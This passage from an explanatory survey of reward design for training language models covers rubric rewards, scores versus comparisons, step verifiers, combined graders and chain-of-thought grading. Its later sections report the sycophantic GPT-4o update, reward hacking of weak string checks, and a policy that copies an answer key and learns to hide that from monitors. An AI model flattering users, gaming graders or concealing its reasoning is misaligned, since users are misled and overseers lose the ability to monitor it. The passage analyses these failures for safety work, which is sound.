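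With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the average share of criteria met on four test sets by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum's 73.4 per cent. The gains were larger on difficult criteria. Yazdani and colleagues sorted the medical and science criteria into eight bands by how often the untrained model met them, and the method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight, including all the hard and very hard ones. On two other models, the average hardly differed from the weighted sum's (0.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher). Each result comes from one training run, so the gain may not be reliable. Policies trained with the method wrote shorter answers than those trained with a weighted sum, which suggests that the gains did not come from padding.

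The same parameters can reduce the amount of judging needed. A criterion that nearly all answers meet, or nearly all miss, provides little information about quality. Yazdani and colleagues judged only the most informative half of the criteria for each group and stayed within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used them all. This shortened each training step by about a quarter in medicine and science.

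Rubric Response Theory still lets several lesser criteria outweigh an essential one, because meeting any further criterion always raises the reward. Discrimination measures how well a criterion agrees with the others, not how much it matters. If a policy often writes charming explanations of wrong train times, getting the time right will be a poor guide to the other verdicts, and the method will probably give that criterion less influence. When only half the criteria are judged, the program may also skip an essential criterion that every answer currently meets, and then fail to detect when the policy stops meeting it. A developer could avoid these problems by checking the essential criterion separately and using the inferred quality only for answers that pass.

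## Tests of scores against comparisons, up to September 2026

Most of the experiments described so far changed the judge, the data or the amount of computing along with the kind of signal, so they cannot show whether scores or comparisons make the better reward. The few direct tests had conflicting results. Comparisons did better than step values in rStar-Math, but neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better in the Atari experiments of 2017. From 2024, several groups ran tests that kept the answers and the starting model the same and changed mainly the signal.

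### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) collected both scores and comparisons for the same pairs of answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first gave each answer the five HelpSteer2 ratings that Li's decision tree later used. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie.

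The comparisons correlated strongly with the differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90), but annotators also consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Agreement between annotators on the raw comparisons was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings was 0.791. Because the filtering removed the hardest comparisons, the higher figure for comparisons does not show that people compare more consistently than they rate.

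The researchers then trained reward models on the two kinds of label, always starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the comparisons they tried the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the version with a margin from Llama 2, and a new version that multiplies the loss by the strength of preference $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \ln \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

A "much better" pair then counts as if it appeared three times in the data. Unlike the margin, this weighting does not require the two scores to differ by any particular amount.

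| Training signal | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings alone | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the plain loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

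Ratings and comparisons performed almost equally well once the loss made good use of the strength of preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and extrapolating the change in parameters from the ratings model to the combined model raised the score further, to 94.1. But the smaller gaps in the table mean little, because the researchers used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report.

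The two kinds of model also score answers on different scales. A model trained on helpfulness ratings gives scores between about 0 and 4, and a 3 means "mostly helpful" for any question. The best combined model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A developer who wants to discard every training answer below a fixed standard therefore needs the ratings model.

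When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with the best combined model, the choice of training algorithm mattered far more than any of these differences. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. Their version of REINFORCE compared each of four sampled answers with the average of the other three.

### Fitting scores or fitting differences

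Developers who already have numerical scores can still choose to train on differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, published in September, ask when this choice helps. Their value regression fits the score of each answer. For question $x$, answer $a_j$ with observed score $r_j$, and a model $f$, it minimises the average of

$$\big(f(x, a_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

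Value difference regression fits the difference between two answers to the same question, minimising the average of

$$\big([f(x, a_j) - f(x, a_k)] - [r_j - r_k]\big)^2$$

Both methods use the same scores, so the test isolates the loss from the way people or judges supply labels.

The two methods differ when scores contain an amount that depends on the question alone. Suppose a judge marks explanations of the train times generously and explanations of the tides harshly, but always gives one extra point for each step shown:

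| Question | Steps shown | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 7 |
| Train | 2 | 8 |
| Tides | 3 | 3 |
| Tides | 4 | 4 |

Suppose also that the reward model is very simple, with one weight for the number of steps and one constant. Value regression fits the line closest to all four points, which is 9 − 1.4 × steps. The model therefore subtracts 1.4 points for each step and scores the worse answer higher on both questions. Value difference regression uses only the difference between the two scores within each question. In both questions, one extra step goes with one extra point, so the model learns the correct weight of +1. The judge's generosity towards the train question raises both of that question's scores, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

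A more flexible model could avoid the mistake by learning a separate constant for each of the two questions. The benefit of using differences therefore depends on how poorly the model represents the shift.

Differences also have a weakness, because they carry little information about correctness when the policy gets a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Suppose it nearly always gets the train question right and a harder timetable question wrong. Comparing scores across the two questions would show that correct answers score higher. Within either question, almost every pair consists of two right answers or two wrong ones, so the difference between their scores gives no information about correctness. If 2 per cent of the answers to a question go against the usual result, on average only about one of the 28 pairs among eight answers compares a right answer with a wrong one,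 and 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no such pair.

Lee and colleagues derive limits on the prediction error of both methods for models that add up weighted features. Leaving out constants and some further terms that vanish when there is no misfit, the limits are

$$\text{scores: } \varepsilon + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2 \alpha^2 d}{N^2} \qquad\qquad \text{differences: } \frac{\sigma^2 d'}{N} + \frac{R^2 \alpha'^2 d'}{N^2}$$

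Here $N$ is the number of scored answers, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the scores, and $R$ is the largest possible score. The number of weights to learn is $d$ for scores and $d' \le d$ for differences. The first term, $\varepsilon$, is the misfit that the shift causes, and more data does not reduce it. Using differences removes this term, but the last term in the limit for differences contains $\alpha'$, which grows when informative pairs are rare. These are upper limits, so comparing them does not prove which method will do better in a given case.

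Lee and colleagues tested both effects in a simulation. Each of 200 contexts offered eight actions in two groups, and only the group affected an action's true value. The data contained eight sampled actions per context, mostly from one group. They measured regret, the value lost by taking the action the fitted model scores highest instead of the best one. The table gives the regret from fitting scores minus the regret from fitting differences, so a positive number means fitting differences did better. The size of the shift is relative to the typical size of the true values.

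| Share of data from the rarer group | No shift | Shift 0.25 | Shift 0.5 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.000 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.034 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

When the data had no shift, fitting scores was better in every tested case, but only very slightly unless the rarer group was missing. A shift half the size of the true values was enough to make fitting differences better, and by a larger margin. In this simulation, fitting differences was the safer choice as long as the data contained a few informative pairs. With such pairs, a mixture of the two losses, in a proportion chosen by testing on held-out contexts, performed almost as well as the better method. The mixture failed when the rarer group was missing, because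 the held-out test also used only differences.

The language-model test used 1,000 prompts from seven collections of chat, mathematics, programming and summarization tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 answers to each. Lee and colleagues represented every answer as 3,072 numbers from the model's last layer, and fitted weights for these numbers to the scores of an existing reward model. They trained on 800 prompts and tested on the other 200, where the fitted model picked one of the 1,000 answers to each prompt. Regret was the gap between that answer's score and the highest score among the 1,000. With 512 labelled answers per training prompt, fitting differences lowered regret by 9.7 and 13.0 per cent for two Skywork reward models and by 24.0 per cent for ArmoRM.

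The advantage was statistically clear for all three reward models only with 64 or more labelled answers per prompt, far more than the two to nine that developers usually collect from people. It is also unclear why differences helped. The Skywork models were trained on comparisons, which would be unaffected by adding a constant to every score for a prompt, so their scores may well contain the kind of shift that spoils value regression. But the gain was largest for ArmoRM, whose scores come from predicted ratings. The test involved choosing among stored answers, not training a policy.

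A smaller experiment used the learned scores to guide a tree search, as rStar-Math did. On 100 competition problems, searches guided by a linear scorer solved 16 when it was trained on comparisons and 15 when it was trained on values. Searches guided by a small neural network solved 13 and 10, respectively. With only one search per method, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

GRPO, like value difference regression, ignores any amount shared by the scores of all answers to a question, but this does not correct a reward model that has learned the wrong weights. With the weight of −1.4 from the example, GRPO would train the policy to leave out steps. A developer who intends to use GRPO has good reason to fit differences, because the level of the scores does not affect training and fitting it can distort the weights.

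Fitting differences need not take more computing either. If $e_j$ is the error in the model's prediction for answer $j$, and $\bar e$ is the average error over the question's $n$ answers, then

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{j<k} (e_j - e_k)^2 = \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2$$

The program can subtract each question's average error without forming the pairs. A judge that compares answers directly cannot avoid forming pairs this way, so developers turned to tournaments.

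### The same choice for step labels

Step verifiers usually train on separate labels, most of which are positive. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1 per cent of the steps in OpenAI's human-labelled collection are correct, but only 14.2 per cent of the solutions are, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first mistake. They argue that training on mostly positive labels teaches verifiers to approve plausible steps too readily. A strong 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier accepted 69.34 per cent of the wrong steps in the PRMBench test.

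This verifier was trained further on a fixed set of correct and incorrect steps, once with the usual loss for separate labels and once with rStar-Math's ranking loss on pairs of steps. Its false-positive rate fell to 67.26 per cent with separate labels and to 61.75 per cent with pairs.

This is a fair test of the loss, but a false-positive rate alone can mislead. A comparison loss does not fix the level of the scores, so if all of them drift downwards, fewer wrong steps will pass the threshold even if the verifier ranks steps no better than before. It will then also reject more correct steps. The full method, PRISM, shows both changes:

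| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Ratio of acceptance rates, wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 69.3% | 4.3% | 0.72 |
| Separate labels, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 0.71 |
| Comparisons, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 0.66 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 0.54 |

PRISM adds artificial pairs and introduces the closest pairs last. To make an artificial pair, it takes a later step from the same solution and labels it as a wrong step at an earlier point. For the train question, "the train arrives at 17:15" would count as a wrong first step because the addition has not been done. This trains the verifier to detect gaps in the reasoning, but may cause it to reject solutions that sensibly skip an obvious step.

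Agrawal and colleagues consider false positives much more harmful than false negatives. Suppose a verifier marks whole solutions as right or wrong and a developer picks any solution it accepts. If a share $p$ of the policy's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong solutions and rejects a share $\beta$ of right ones, then with many samples the chance of picking a right solution approaches

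$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, the limit is 83 per cent, however many solutions the policy writes. With $\alpha = 0$, the limit is 100 per cent for any $\beta$ below 1, so rejecting correct solutions only increases the number of samples needed. This is the basis of their claim. But real verifiers make both mistakes, and raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.2 in the first case lowers the limit to 80 per cent. The limit depends on the ratio $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. The last column of the table gives the same ratio for single steps, and it improves clearly under PRISM, so the method does more than make the verifier stricter.

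Agrawal and colleagues also used both verifiers as rewards when training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. PRISM raised the score from 31.2 to 42.5 per cent on GSM8K and from 14.2 to 15.8 per cent on a 500-problem subset of MATH, but scores on two other tests fell slightly. The baseline was the verifier before any further training, so this experiment does not show how much of the gain came from comparisons.

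### Reward models, rules and reasoning judges at Meta

The Meta researchers who built the Principia Collection also compared three kinds of reward in March 2026. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions, using an ordinary reward model, the rule-based checker math-verify, or a judge model that reasons before giving a score. The questions came in two sets of 3,000, one with answers that rules can check and one with answers that rules cannot reliably check. The table gives average scores on five mathematics competitions, where the model averaged 35.2 before training.

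| Reward | Sees the reference answer | Easy-to-check questions | Hard-to-check questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Skywork, 8 billion parameters) | no | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Rules (math-verify) | yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained reasoning judge (32 billion parameters) | no | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Trained reasoning judge (32 billion parameters) | yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The rules worked well where they could identify a right answer, and hardly at all elsewhere. The reasoning judge did best on both sets, even without reference answers. But it was four times as large as the reward model and, unlike the reward model, had been trained on 18,774 of this policy's answers, which GPT-OSS-120B had marked right or wrong.

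Some of the other runs come closer to a fair comparison. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to reason and give a score, the policy reached only 35.7 on the hard-to-check questions, slightly less than with the Skywork reward model of the same size and family, so asking for written reasoning was evidently not enough. The policy reached 38.8 when the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained to reason, judged its own answers, and 41.9 when the 32-billion-parameter version judged them without special training. The judge's ability to work through the mathematics seems to matter more than whether it writes an explanation before giving the reward.

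For open-ended requests, the researchers used the same judge throughout but varied how it judged answers. The small Qwen model generated answers in groups of eight and judged them separately, against one randomly chosen answer from the group, in every possible pair, or in every possible group of three. It gave numerical scores in each case, and training used each answer's average score. The last three columns give win rates according to larger judge models.

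| Form of judgement | Judgements per group | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Separate | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Against one answer, both orders | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Every group of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

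Comparing answers side by side helped on all three tests, but it also used more judgements than separate scoring, which was not repeated to match, so part of the improvement may come from averaging. Showing three answers at once helped only on the hard prompts. The Skywork reward model, which needs one quick calculation per answer, reached 43.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, almost as high as comparing the full set of pairs, but it did worse on both parts of Arena-Hard.

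### Benchmark accuracy and training results

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which takes much less compute than training a policy with every candidate. Benchmark accuracy is a fairly good guide to how well a reward model selects answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its test were also better at choosing among several solutions to mathematics and programming problems. But for training, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

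Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, to close this gap. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, and in most categories the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. A new category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.0 and a wrong answer 1.5, it ranks both right answers first, but the difference between them is larger than the difference between "green" and the wrong answer. This lowers the model's benchmark score, because in training such a model would push the policy harder towards "red" than towards being correct.

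Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-$n$ sampling, but were a useful but incomplete guide to results from PPO training. Malik and colleagues found that results could fall sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model, so the highest-scoring reward model could be a poor choice for a particular policy.

Meta's experiments support this. The Skywork model in the mathematics comparison had the top RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, but using it as the reward on the hard-to-check questions raised the policy's average by less than one point. The benchmark may be easier in one important way, because its answers come from 20 different models, some of them instructed to make mistakes. In GRPO, a reward model has to separate several answers from one policy, which are likely to be much more alike.

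Testing on the policy's own answers would address that difference, and training a judge on them raised the policy's score to 43.4, from 41.9 with the same judge without special training. Judges trained on another model's answers became more accurate on that model's answers, but the policies they trained scored slightly lower than 41.9, at 41.1 and 40.4. Even accuracy on the policy's own answers did not reliably predict the policy's score. With reference answers, the trained judge was correct on about 92 per cent of held-out examples, roughly ten points more than without them, but the resulting policies differed by only 0.2 points.

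## How developers combine the signals

Developers mix signals because people ask a released model for calculations, code, advice and conversation, and no single signal suits all of these. They either give each kind of question its own signal or combine several scores for the same answer. Researchers studying what one signal contributes isolate it from the others.

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek mostly used rules to score reasoning questions and reward models to score general ones. GRPO ignores the scale of a group's rewards, so weighting a question's only signal has no effect. Developers instead balance the signals by choosing how many questions of each kind to include and how long to train on them. When several scores apply to the same answer, their weights can determine which answer training favours.

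### Rules, reward models and judges in GLM-5

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a mixture for general requests. Its developers treat correctness as the foundation, but they also want answers that are empathetic, insightful and close to the way people write. They use three types of reward because different tasks need different signals:

- Rules give precise scores that a person can interpret, but only for qualities that a program can check.
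- Outcome reward models are learned models that score the finished answer.
- Generative reward models are language models that judge an answer by writing text, like the judge models in the ranking experiments.

The developers expect the mixture to balance precision, efficiency and robustness, with each type making up for weaknesses in the others. This works only if the signals make different mistakes. If a reward model and a judge model both overrate long answers, the sum of their scores will too. Developers who notice this fault can correct it with a rule that limits length.

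GLM-5's developers also used answers written by human experts as anchors for style and quality. According to *GLM-5*, training only on model-generated text tends to produce writing that people recognise as a model's, often wordy and formulaic. The human examples give the policy a standard that stays fixed as its own writing changes. In RankBuffer, by contrast, the policy's own earlier answers gradually filled the top of the scale.

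### A formula written by the customer

OpenAI's documentation for reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that let customers train its o4-mini reasoning model on their own tasks, shows a mixture in full. The customer supplied questions and a grader, which is a program or model that gives each sampled answer a number. OpenAI's *Graders* lists these types:

| Grader | What it does | Output |
|---|---|---|
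| String check | tests whether the answer equals or contains a stored text | 0 or 1 |
| Text similarity | measures how close the answer is to a reference text | 0 to 1 |
| Score model | has a judge model rate the answer according to the customer's instructions | a number in a range the customer sets |
| Python | runs the customer's own program | a number |
| Multigrader | combines the other graders' scores by a formula | a number |

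A grader received one sampled answer and the stored data for its question. Customers could use rules, reference answers and weighted checklists, but the service had no grader for ranking sampled answers against each other. Microsoft documents the same kind of combined grader for its own fine-tuning service.

The worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each answer has a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. A string check compares the verdict with the stored one, and GPT-4o rates the explanation from 0 to 1. The formula is

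```
0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation
```

where `compliant` is the result of the string check. An answer with the right verdict scores at least 0.5 and one with the wrong verdict at most 0.5, so a good explanation can never lift a wrong verdict above a right one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would remove this protection. A wrong verdict with a perfect explanation would then score 0.6, while a right verdict with an explanation rated 0.25 would score 0.55.

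The weights matter less once the policy gets the verdict right every time, because the string check then gives every answer the same score and cancels out. In GRPO, the judge model's score for the explanation would then determine the whole update, even with a weight of only 0.05. Each signal's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary within a group.

The judge's instructions can also lead it to reward the wrong thing. One question in the example asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy document does not mention this, so the right verdict is "needs review". Under the instructions, the judge gives 0.5 to the claim that the company encrypts data in transit and at rest, and 0.25 to the vaguer claim that encryption protects all data. If every sampled answer made one of these two claims and gave the same verdict, training would favour the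 more specific unsupported claim.

### Gates and trees in a formula

Customers could also multiply scores, take the smaller or larger of two, or round them down, which was enough to build gates and small decision trees. Suppose a customer grades the four answers to the train question with a string check called `time` and a judge's rating called `clarity`. The judge gives 1.0 to the clear explanations (A and C) and 0.25 to the terse ones (B and D). The table shows the advantages under three formulas, assuming that training uses GRPO. (OpenAI's guide specifies only "policy-gradient updates", a broader class of methods.)

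| Formula | A (right, clear) | B (right, terse) | C (wrong, clear) | D (wrong, terse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0.5 * time + 0.5 * clarity` | +1.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| `time * clarity` | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| `time * (0.5 + 0.5 * clarity)` | +1.39 | +0.51 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

Multiplying the two scores stops wrong answers from earning anything, but it also makes B less probable, because a right answer with a low clarity rating falls below the group's average. The third formula keeps the gate and guarantees half of the reward for the right time. Rounding turns it into a decision tree:

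```
time * (0.5 + 0.5 * floor(clarity + 0.5))
```

The function `floor` rounds down to a whole number, so `floor(clarity + 0.5)` is 1 when clarity is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The tree has three leaves, worth 0 for a wrong time, 0.5 for a right time with an unclear explanation, and 1 for a right time with a clear one. OpenAI advises against such abrupt changes in score where smooth ones are possible, because gradual changes let the training algorithm detect which improvements help. Bewley and colleagues' reward trees had the same weakness when the true reward changed smoothly.

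A gate with a weak check can let bad answers through. One version of the string check gives 1 to any answer that contains the stored text, so an answer that listed every possible arrival time would contain "17:15" and pass. To detect this kind of hacking, OpenAI recommends comparing the grader's scores with human experts' ratings, since a policy that exploits the grader will get high scores from it but low ratings from the experts. It also advises customers to collect answers that experts have ranked and to check that the grader's scores follow the same order. Mu and colleagues used ranked answers in a similar way when they fitted the weights for Rule-Based Rewards.

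According to the guide, the method suits only tasks where experts working independently would agree on the answers and the untrained model succeeds some of the time. Customers should also make it hard to guess correctly, for example by replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones. Several dozen to a few hundred examples are enough for a first test. OpenAI has since closed the fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down, including its graders, although existing customers could still start training jobs for some months.

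### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, shows what can go wrong when a developer changes the mixture of training signals. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. GPT-4o was a chat model, not a reasoning model, but OpenAI trained it with the same kind of reinforcement learning.

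OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update also changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

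Changes that look harmless separately can together lead training to reinforce flattery. Suppose a user describes a rash plan, and the policy writes one candid reply and one flattering reply. The candid reply scores 0.3 higher on the primary signal, and the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher on each of two new signals. If the reward is the sum of the signals, the candid reply still leads by 0.1 after the developer adds either new signal alone, but trails by 0.1 after the developer adds both. Training then reinforces flattery, even though the weight of the primary signal has not changed. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its formula and the changes to memory and data may not have involved new reward signals.

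OpenAI's standard evaluations gave good results, but they missed the problem because none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so part of the test used the same kind of judgement that the company had just added to the reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

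Most of the changes OpenAI announced concerned testing. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had also promised to refine its training methods to steer the model away from flattery. Outsiders cannot tell from these commitments whether OpenAI kept the thumbs signal or how much weight it gave that signal.

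The episode is good evidence that the effect of a reward signal depends on the other signals around it, and that testing each change separately is not enough. It is much weaker evidence about the right weight for user feedback, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once, and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. Such a comparison could show whether the signal alone caused the flattery, or whether a smaller weight would have kept its benefits.

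OpenAI discloses far less about the rewards for its own products than about those it documented for customers. In its account of the episode, it lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' preferences and agreement with its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave) among the things it considers, but gives no weights. The system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini describes their training in general terms as reinforcement learning, which is not evidence for or against any particular method or weighting.

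### Keeping the reasoning from the graders

Developers also have to decide whether a grader may read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. In September 2026, after its agents had attacked outside systems, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers of the most advanced models should document the safety of a training run before continuing it. One guideline is that automated graders should not have access to the model's chain of thought, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

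Withholding the chain of thought from the grader is meant to keep it useful for monitoring. Suppose a policy finds the answer key to the train question in an open file, and its chain of thought mentions copying the time. A monitor can detect the cheating by reading that text. If a grader also reads it and lowers the reward, training discourages both the copying and the mention of it. Omitting the mention may be the easier change, and the policy can then keep copying undetected. A grader that cannot see the chain of thought cannot create this particular incentive.

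The guidelines still recommend penalising attempts to exploit the training environment, so the graders need to detect these attempts by other means, such as a record of the files the policy opened. The guidelines also recommend a separate live monitoring system that can pause a run. If a developer turned that system's warnings into penalties, the policy would again have an incentive to hide its reasoning, even if no grader read the reasoning directly.

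This practice conflicts with some of the methods in earlier sections. A step verifier used as a reward has to read the steps. In ArenaRL, the judge read the reasoning and tool calls behind each travel plan, and DeepSeek's safety reward model read R1's reasoning as well as its summary. This gave the developers information about how the policy reached its answer, but risked training it to write reasoning that the judge scores highly. Methods such as TreeRL avoid part of this trade-off because they give credit to individual steps without having a judge read them.

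OpenAI has not always kept to its own rule. Using a new automated system, it discovered that graders had received the chain of thought in some training runs for models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Because the accidental grading was limited, the finding does not show that deliberate grading throughout a run would be safe.

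Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) reports two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. One is how well the model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The other is how much it can control what it writes in its chain of thought, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. Both measures are imperfect, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring will become harder as models become more capable.
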